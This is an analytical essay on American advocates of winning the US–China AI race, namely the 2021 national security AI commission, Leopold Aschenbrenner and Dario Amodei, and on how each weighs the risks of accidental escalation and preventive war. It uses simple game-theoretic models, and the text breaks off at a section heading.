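# Advocates of winning the AI race and how they weigh the risk of war

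## Key ideas, and the 2021 commission that urged an American lead

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies do most of the building, but both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

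Since 2021, several American commissions and writers have argued that the United States and its allies must keep a lead, with their best AI months or years ahead of China's. The earliest were thinking of AI for planning, targeting and cyber defense. Later ones expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do all or nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Some also expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The main tool for holding a lead is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear AI advantage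 and offers other countries a share of the benefits if they join.

The race could lead to war in three main ways. One is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through error, accident or misreading, against the leaders' wishes. Suppose two navies' drones meet in disputed waters. One side's software mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, and the other side's drones fire back before any officer understands what has happened. A close race raises this danger because both sides skimp on testing to avoid falling behind. Crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, lowers the danger because leaders can take the time to find out what went wrong.

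A war can also start on purpose. A side that expects to be much weaker later may prefer to fight now, in what is called a preventive attack. This happens because of a commitment problem. The side that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise, so the two sides fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. A nuclear deterrent, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, ordinarily prevents such attacks, unless the weakening side believes that its rival's AI will soon make those forces useless.

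Finally, the side that wins the race may become an aggressor. It could attack with few losses if it gained a decisive advantage, which is military superiority so great that the other side cannot resist, even with nuclear weapons. A longer American lead protects against a victorious China but also gives China more reason to consider a preventive attack.

### The commission and its case for leading

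Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a defense bill in 2018. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The commissioners adopted the final report unanimously and published it on March 1, 2021. They served in a personal capacity, but many of their employers had bid for government AI contracts, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, and Amazon was then in court over a $10 billion contract awarded to Microsoft.

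A commission with that membership was unlikely to recommend buying less AI, and Congress had not asked it to consider doing so. Klare (2021) noted in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that Congress wanted "means and methods" for maintaining an American "technological advantage". The commissioners assumed that a lead was desirable and worked out how to keep it.

The commissioners gave their reasons in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*. They wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They argued that advances in AI build on one another and reward whoever moves first. They also warned that human operators cannot keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyber attacks that AI directs at machine speed, so defending without AI would be "an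 invitation to disaster". The commissioners feared for democracy too. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI for surveillance at home "a chilling precedent". The executive summary bases its case on AI that already existed or that the commissioners thought was close, not on AGI.

The commission's most concrete proposal for keeping the lead concerned chips. It wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced microelectronics, where each generation is a manufacturing step toward smaller and faster circuits. American factories no longer made the most sophisticated chips, most of which came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water. Schmidt and Work suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive production at home. To maintain the gap, the commission also wanted to hold China back with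 export controls on chip-making equipment, which would need the help of the Netherlands and Japan.

The commission set the armed forces a target of being "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines the term modestly, as having the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations, and personnel with basic digital literacy. The commissioners also asked for $32 billion a year in non-defense AI research funding by 2026 and a White House technology council under the vice president.

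### Autonomous weapons and unintended escalation

The commission (NSCAI) dealt with the danger of war mainly in Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The chapter opens with four judgments about autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention.

The commissioners first held that militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully, provided that a human commander or operator authorizes the use and that engineers have designed and tested the weapons properly. They argued partly on humanitarian grounds, citing a study that traced about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Better target recognition might prevent some of these. The commissioners also held that once someone has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may carry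 out the remaining steps alone, with more frequent human checks in a city than underwater or in space.

The commission next judged existing Defense Department procedures good enough to ensure that weapons are safe and lawful. It pointed to Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the directive, senior officials must also approve weapons before development and again before fielding. Third, the commission saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. Russia had sent poorly performing robotic ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

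In its last judgment, the commission refused to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The commission argued that even with a definition, nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons and no state would grant it. It also argued that Russian and Chinese promises would probably be "empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. It was open to regulating particular types of weapon if verification became possible.

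The commission warned that unchecked global use of the weapons risked "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". Systems might fail, rival systems might interact on the battlefield in untested ways, or people and machines might misread signals. The faster pace of AI-enabled war would also leave less time to stop a clash from spreading.

Five recommendations followed:

- The United States should state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same.
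- American officials should discuss AI and crisis stability in their existing strategic dialogue with Russia and start an equivalent one with China. These talks might lead to an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and to "automated escalation tripwires" that stop a system from escalating without human approval.
- The United States and its allies should develop shared standards for building, testing and using AI-enabled weapons.
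- The Departments of Defense and Energy should research ways to verify future arms control agreements, such as tamper-proof records of a weapon's operation that inspectors could spot-check.
- The government should fund research on preventing proliferation, including features that stop unauthorized users from operating or reprogramming a weapon.

### Why an unverifiable pledge might still help

The commission rejected a weapons ban partly because no one could verify it, but recommended a nuclear pledge with the same problem. It defended the pledge as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma", reasoning that states have less incentive to build risky automated launch systems if they trust their rivals not to build them.

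A simple model shows what this argument requires. A state has four possible outcomes, scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the state gets 4 if it alone automates, 3 if both sides refrain, 2 if both automate and 1 if it alone refrains. Automating gives the state a better outcome whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), and a promise to refrain that nobody can check doesn't change that.

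The commission's argument works if states rank the outcomes differently, as in what game theorists call an assurance game. An automated launch system endangers its owner too, since a false alarm could start a war that destroys both countries. A state may therefore score mutual restraint at 4, automating alone at 3, mutual automation at 2 and refraining alone at 1. Its best choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Refraining is better whenever *p* is above one half, and even an unverifiable pledge might raise a doubtful government's estimate of *p* above that level.

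This would also explain how the commission could consistently favor the nuclear pledge and oppose the ban. Autonomous drones may win battles for whoever has them, so their case is closer to a true prisoner's dilemma.

The commissioners admitted in a note that some leaders may trust machines more than subordinates to carry out a launch order, and that their argument is incomplete because a political pledge does not remove that motive. They cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate regardless of what its rival does.

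### The arms-race objection

Critics objected more to the race than to these safeguards. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, found "a distinct Cold War character" in the commission's treatment of AI as the factor that would decide future wars. He was more satisfied with its approach to escalation. Arms control experts had met commission representatives in November 2020 and warned that combat run by AI on both sides could outpace human understanding and end in the unintended use of nuclear weapons. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. Klare acknowledged that the commission adopted all of these in some form.

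The campaigners for a ban got much less. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said in January 2021, while the commissioners were still debating their text, that the focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races" (Dastin and Dave, *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). Human Rights Watch (2022), a co-founder of the campaign, later argued that a treaty would slow arms races by stigmatizing weapons without human control, whereas delay gives developers time to perfect them. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* extended the criticism from weapons to the whole program, which it said would "fuel a new arms race in emerging technologies with little end in sight".

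The commission replied that restraint would be one-sided, because rivals were already building these systems and would ignore a ban, leaving the American military too slow to defend itself against them. Work added that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people do, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Experts from a humanitarian tradition doubted it. An article in Just Security setting out the Red Cross position pointed out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, and that international limits would reduce the risk of escalation as well as the danger to civilians.

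The reply is a good argument against disarming unilaterally, but a much weaker one for trying to win. An army can need AI to defend itself without its country needing a two-generation lead in chips, but the commission treated the two as a single requirement. The critics' case was also incomplete, because arms races can be long and expensive and still end peacefully, and the critics seldom explained how this one would lead to war.

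The commissioners did not directly address whether the pursuit of a lead could itself provoke an attack, though they had heard a version of this concern. In an October 2020 submission, the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups urged them to balance the pursuit of military advantage against the dangers of arms races and unintended escalation. In Chapter 4, the commissioners wrote that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favor fast reactions over human oversight. They also hoped that a nuclear pledge would ease rivals' fear of an American "bolt-from-the-blue strike". They proposed better procedures and clearer statements to address these risks, but did not ask how Chinese leaders would respond to the prospect of permanent inferiority.

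The strategy chapter has the same limit. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* rejected a complete break with China in favor of "targeted disentanglement" and proposed a high-level dialogue on technology. The harms the commissioners weighed were to trade, research and innovation. Elsewhere in the report, they warned that a rival that suddenly denied advanced chips to the United States could gain "the upper hand in every domain of warfare", but they did not apply the same reasoning to how China might see American export controls.

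Their forecast may be part of the explanation. They thought China was catching up, so the United States had more to fear from waiting than China did, and they proposed to respond with research money and factories. Preventive attack becomes a more pressing worry when an author expects America to pull far ahead, and Schmidt himself discussed that danger in 2025.

### What became of the recommendations

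The advice on nuclear launch has fared best. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Chinese experts had hesitated over an equivalent commitment in unofficial talks before 2021, but in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Guerra (2025) called the emphasis on human control a modest but significant entry point for wider arms control talks.

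The 2024 statement cannot be verified, as the commission expected, and it covers only the decision to launch, not how much AI informs that decision. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning and launch detection, where it might filter out false alarms. A president with a few minutes to decide could still depend heavily on AI output. The State Department commissioned CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which examines how American, Russian and Chinese uses of AI could raise or lower nuclear risks.

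The proposed talks have progressed further with China than with Russia. American officials suspended their strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which closed the channel the commission had hoped to use. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed, according to the American account, to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make accidents and misreadings less dangerous. They have no means of enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power.

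Trump and Xi went further at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By his account, advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which leaves open whether it could be autonomous for minor ones. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, adds that Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. The commission had also favored agreeing on safeguards while continuing to race. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the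 understanding would work in practice.

The United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Wareham dismissed it as "flawed" and called for binding law instead, Gizmodo reported. The campaign for a treaty has continued but has not produced one. Officials from 96 countries attended the first UN General Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The American military has sped up its adoption of such weapons. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was promoting an autonomous warfare command, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

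Less is publicly known about what followed from the two research recommendations. Diplomacy has not solved verification, since the 2026 arrangements with China do without it. On proliferation, the commissioners looked to a precedent from the 1970s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon. NSCAI was unsure whether AI had an equivalent that would make a rival's weapons safer without making them much more effective. Armed forces have since used AI tools in combat in Ukraine and the Middle East.

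## Aschenbrenner in 2024: a long lead as protection against war

The commission based its case on AI that existed in 2021 or seemed close. Three years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner based his on superintelligence, which he expected before the end of the decade. He had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, by his account after he sent its board a memo about security (Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. One chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", argues that a long American lead is probably the safest way through the arrival of superintelligence.

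Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund on the same thesis, so he gains when investors come to share his forecasts. The fund held $1.5 billion by October 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in a Fortune profile, and later grew to $45 billion. In July 2026 its bets on AI stocks, made with borrowed money, went wrong and it nearly collapsed, surviving with about $10 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. His financial interest is a good reason to check his argument closely, though it doesn't refute it.

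### From a technical lead to military dominance

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a gap of that size. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

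But the coalition in the Gulf War already had its better equipment in the field, while a country that has only superior designs must still build the weapons and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would automate the factories too, producing "billions of drones". He also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the first superintelligences could hack an opposing military and shut it down. He admits that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow all this down.

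He wants America to have this advantage because he fears what a dictator would do with it. A ruler with an obedient robotic army and police would no longer need to fear coups or revolts, and could stay in power permanently. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but thinks its record is too bad for anyone to take the chance.

### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

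Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so it could still threaten its enemy's cities while losing a conventional war. Aschenbrenner therefore has to claim that superintelligence would overcome nuclear forces as well. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones to slip in and sabotage the weapons. Missile defense would stop whatever remained, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

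These are separate physical problems, and more intelligence helps with some parts more than others. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can detect fainter signals in the noise, but someone still has to put sensors across a large part of the ocean. A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine but harder to hit. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher moving at 50 kilometers an hour could reach any point within 25 kilometers, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometers. The attacker must track the launcher until impact or already have weapons nearby.

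On missile defense, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. Roughly half of the 300 were slow drones, and all carried conventional explosives. Letting through one weapon in a hundred would be disastrous in a nuclear attack, even though it is an excellent result against an attack like Iran's.

An illustrative calculation shows how hard it would be to stop every missile. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles, a surprise attack destroys each with probability 0.95, and defenses stop each survivor with probability 0.9. Each missile then gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. To cut that to 1%, the attacker would have to make each missile about fifty times less likely to get through. The calculation treats the missiles as independent,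 which they may not be, since a successful cyberattack could disable many at once and an unexpected decoy could save many.

A military with superintelligence and years to build sensors and interceptors might meet this standard. One with a lead of a few months would have to rely largely on hacking, and no president could rehearse the full attack beforehand. China would also adapt, perhaps by building more missiles and decoys or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Launching on warning would help preserve its deterrent, but its leaders would have only minutes to recognize a false alarm.

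Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore plausible if the lead is long but weak if it is short. But Chinese leaders who merely suspect he is right have a reason to act early.

### The two-year lead and the offer to China

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead mostly because it would give the United States time to make sure that it can control its AI. He thinks this may require a pause of about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. With a two-year lead, the country could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind.

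Aschenbrenner fears a race so close that neither side could slow down without falling behind. Both would rush toward AI that they could not reliably control, while new weapons repeatedly upset the military balance. Even a narrow American win would probably be "a pyrrhic victory".

If the United States had a lead of about two years, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China a deal as soon as it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to agree because they will know they cannot win. He wants the deal to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI.

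Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power. But under that bargain, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to stay without them. The Soviet Union did not have to accept a world in which its own weapons no longer protected it, which is closer to what China would face.

### Why he thinks a treaty would fail

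Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that Washington and Beijing could agree on limits before either pulls ahead. In his view, governments that take AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted by "breakout", a secret crash program to reach superintelligence first, and would fear that the other was already attempting it.

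A footnote in *Situational Awareness* contrasts an AI agreement with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. Secretly building more would not have protected either side from retaliation, so cheating gained little. Agreements are much less stable when they leave very few weapons or when technology is changing fast, because a small violation can then overturn the balance. Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, as a case where disarmament in such conditions made matters worse. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also opposes an agreement.

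Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout depends on a treaty cheater gaining a decisive advantage before anyone notices and responds. He expects the largest AI training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. But a stolen model or a better algorithm could let a cheater manage with far less. His case is strong against a treaty that rests on trust, but weaker if inspectors can count chips and visit data centers.

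Others who take superintelligence just as seriously have drawn the opposite conclusion. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted America to out-compete China but stay open to a deal if verification proved possible. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, proposed a verified slowdown of roughly a decade. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists World War III among the dangers he sees in racing, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal among all major world powers. Any such deal would need an inspection system that could find a secret program before it succeeded, and no government has yet built one.

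### Why a trailing rival might attack

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the race will be dangerous. He writes in a footnote that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". In another footnote, he explains that there will be a limited period before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, and that rivals will have "a big incentive" to disable the leader's AI clusters before it can use superintelligence to build missile defenses or drone swarms. He sees "a real chance" that all this happens during a world war, partly because his date for AGI, about 2027, matched the date by which some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan.

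A long lead reduces the danger of haste, but it does much less to protect the clusters and may well put them in danger, since a rival two years behind has more to fear from waiting than one two months behind. *Please Don’t Win the AI Race* compares this to the Cold War. The Soviet Union could tolerate falling behind because its nuclear weapons kept it safe, but an American device that could stop all those weapons would have forced it into drastic action.

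The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) worked out the theory behind this kind of war. In an example with invented numbers, two states will divide a prize worth 1, once and for all, after the leading state finishes building its AI. The trailing state can attack before then. It would win a war today with probability 0.4, and the war would do it damage worth 0.1, so attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

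If the trailing state waits until its rival has outmatched it, its chance of winning a war falls to 0.05. It would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it could not credibly threaten war and the leader could keep the whole prize. The trailing state therefore attacks now unless the leader promises it at least 0.3 of the prize and it trusts that promise.

The leader would be glad to make that promise. If war also lowers its payoff by 0.1, fighting today leaves it with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while handing over 0.3 in peace leaves it with 0.7. The obstacle is the commitment problem, since the leader would hand over the promised share only after it has pulled ahead. Suppose it offers 0.4. The trailing state should wait only if it thinks the leader is at least 75% likely to keep its word, because 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

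Now suppose that the leader first hardens its defenses, which cuts the trailing state's chance of winning today to 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, the same as waiting and receiving nothing, so the trailing state has no motive to attack even if it believes no promises.

Aschenbrenner's deal looks risky if China could still do serious damage when America made the offer, and workable if America had already protected its clusters. He would make the offer once America's victory was clear. If China could still do serious damage, it would have to decide whether to trust a promise that America would soon be free to break, since nothing would hold America to the bargain the way American military power would hold China to it. If the clusters were already protected, less would depend on the offer. It therefore matters a great deal whether the protection comes before the offer, and he says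 little about this. He wants the clusters in the United States, and Dubach notes that he would use the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter strikes on them. But he stresses protection against theft most, and good security against spies does little to stop a missile or an attack on the power supply.

A promise is also easier to believe if the weaker side keeps some way to enforce it. A working nuclear deterrent would give China one, but by Aschenbrenner's own account, superintelligence would eliminate that deterrent.

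The example understates the harm of war. If the trailing state lost 0.4 or more from the fighting itself, it would not gain by attacking even if it expected to lose everything later, and a nuclear war could easily do that much harm. This makes an all-out preventive war unlikely while both deterrents work. The more realistic danger is a limited attack, perhaps sabotage of a few data centers, by a government that hopes the fighting will not escalate. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe but did not attack during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. That is somewhat reassuring, but the Soviet Union expected to build its own bomb, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the loser of this race to stay behind for good.

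### Whether talk of a race creates one

The commission's critics had said in general terms that its program would start an arms race. The political commentator Richard Hanania described how an essay could start one. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence was near and had military uses, but he saw little sign that China viewed AI mainly as a security matter. He thought governments often copy their peers instead of calculating their own interests. For example, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby, China did not start a national program to breed cleverer citizens. It imprisoned him for three years after an outcry among Western ethicists. Hanania thought China might similarly ignore the military side of AI unless the United States made it a priority first. He recommended quietly tightening security at AI companies.

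Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a podcast interview that publishing his essay involved a difficult trade-off, and he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania replied that this missed the danger, because China would react to American policy whether or not Xi Jinping saw the essay.

A better answer, from the essay itself, is that China will compete anyway. Chinese leaders can see AI companies' revenue and the size of their data centers. China also has the means to catch up. In the decade before 2024, it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Aschenbrenner thought weak security made American algorithms easy to steal.

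Washington adopted the language of a race. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes AI companies promoting the idea of a race because it serves them. Aschenbrenner has Chinese readers too. 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) gave Tencent's audience a detailed account of his November 2026 letter to investors within five days. Nobody can say how much this has influenced Beijing compared with the progress of AI itself.

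His answer shows that silence would probably not have kept China out of the competition, but it doesn't show that the rhetoric is harmless. A government can compete hard for AI without believing that its rival plans to make its nuclear weapons useless, and that belief is what gives it a reason to attack. The rhetoric also affects American judgment. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who think an existential contest will end within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He doubted that AGI was close, and AI has since overcome many of the limits he listed, but the pressure he described would be even stronger if the contest really were short and decisive.

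Even if America won, a world with one dominant power might not stay peaceful. Other countries would have reason to band together against America, which might have to keep coercing them to stop them catching up. How often it had to do so would depend on how long its lead lasted. If followers can reproduce an advance within a year or two, American dominance would be temporary, and the incentive to strike would return each time a rival drew close. Aschenbrenner would say that a stable balance is not possible because China will try to win regardless, and that a world dominated by China would be worse. That argument supports keeping up with China more clearly than it supports seeking an advantage that no rival could resist.

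### Which forecasts have held

By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money had been more accurate than those about governments. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget.

Aschenbrenner was less accurate about how China would catch up. Dubach, whose scorecard runs to May 2026, finds that Chinese companies caught up mainly by learning from published research and reverse engineering, not by stealing finished models, though the scorecard would not include undiscovered thefts. The United States also had not responded as Aschenbrenner expected. It had not merged its AI companies into a national project or formed a coalition of democracies to develop AGI, and it had loosened its export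 controls.

Aschenbrenner's assumption that China would make an all-out effort to build AGI remains unproven. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that Beijing was pursuing long-term development while American companies chased superintelligence. Aschenbrenner made his forecast conditional on Chinese leaders recognizing what was at stake, so it could still come true.

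He has been right so far that no treaty would limit the development of superintelligence. But the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the subject, which is more cooperation than a reader of his chapter would expect. Neither has attacked the other's AI clusters, though this is little evidence against his warning about first strikes, which concerned the period just before superintelligence arrives. He now expects it in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

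## Amodei from 2024 to 2026: a coalition of democracies strong enough to deter

Dario Amodei also wants democracies to be ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to decide wars, but he gives allies a much larger role than Aschenbrenner does. He set out his plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

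Amodei expected AI to help medicine almost automatically, but he saw no reason to expect it to favor peace or democracy. It could help either side in a conflict, and would give dictators better tools for propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms of its introduction.

### The entente strategy

The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits, which he calls the carrot, to any country that supports the coalition and its promotion of democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred to give up competing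 and "not fight a superior foe".

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the program President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The precedent is mixed. Dozens of countries wanted the help, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water. The Soviet Union also kept competing, offering reactors to its own allies. China could likewise make a rival offer of AI.

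Amodei hopes the plan will lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without a serious competitor. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought at the time that liberal democracy had triumphed for good. Amodei admits that it hadn't, but thinks a lasting lead in AI could still bring that about. Russia kept its nuclear deterrent after 1991, so the comparison has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation precedent.

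Amodei took the word "entente" from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the Defense Department. He writes in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper setting out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. The most similar published paper is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), whose four authors include RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission. It proposes a small coalition for AI defense with a larger circle of suppliers around it. The coalition would mainly detect AI threats early and prepare countermeasures. The paper takes no position on whether AGI is near.

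The word "entente" recalls the Triple Entente, which linked Britain, France and Russia against Germany before the First World War. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued for fighting before Russia completed its rearmament, which he expected within two or three years. Amodei does not consider a preventive attack in his section on peace and governance or in the essay's footnotes. He comes closest when he writes that democracies would be too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage. That may be true once the coalition is far ahead, but China would have years to watch it form and could attack before then.

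### Doubts about deterrence, and a buffer of a few years

Amodei turned from AI's benefits to its dangers in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If only one country's military had powerful AI, he wrote, its war with any other country would resemble one "between humans and mice". He was not sure that nuclear weapons would save the weaker side. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought AI might find submarines. He feared it might also manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He wanted democracies to strengthen their deterrents, but doubted that anyone could know which defenses would work.

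In a footnote he added that an attacker might call a nuclear power's bluff by invading with drones, on the theory that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He also conceded that "differing assessments" of the deterrent could be destabilizing. If Chinese leaders think their missiles still work and American leaders think AI has made them useless, Washington might push harder in a crisis and mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff.

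Amodei raises these doubts when considering democracies that face an autocracy with better AI. His own plan would put China in the same position relative to democracies, since he wants them to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and contain them. He does not ask how Chinese leaders would act if they had the same doubts about their own missiles.

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wanted to use a lead to gain time for safety. He thought AI development could not be stopped, because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop. But he thought democracies could gain a buffer of a few years by denying China chips, and use it to build AI more carefully. He did not expect the buffer to last longer, because China would learn to make its own chips. Each month used for caution also leaves one less month of military superiority, so a coalition that used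 its whole buffer for safety would have no superiority left to deter with. Amodei thought democracies could slow down somewhat and still win comfortably, but that depends on how long their lead is to begin with.

### From a target of two years to a call for slowing down

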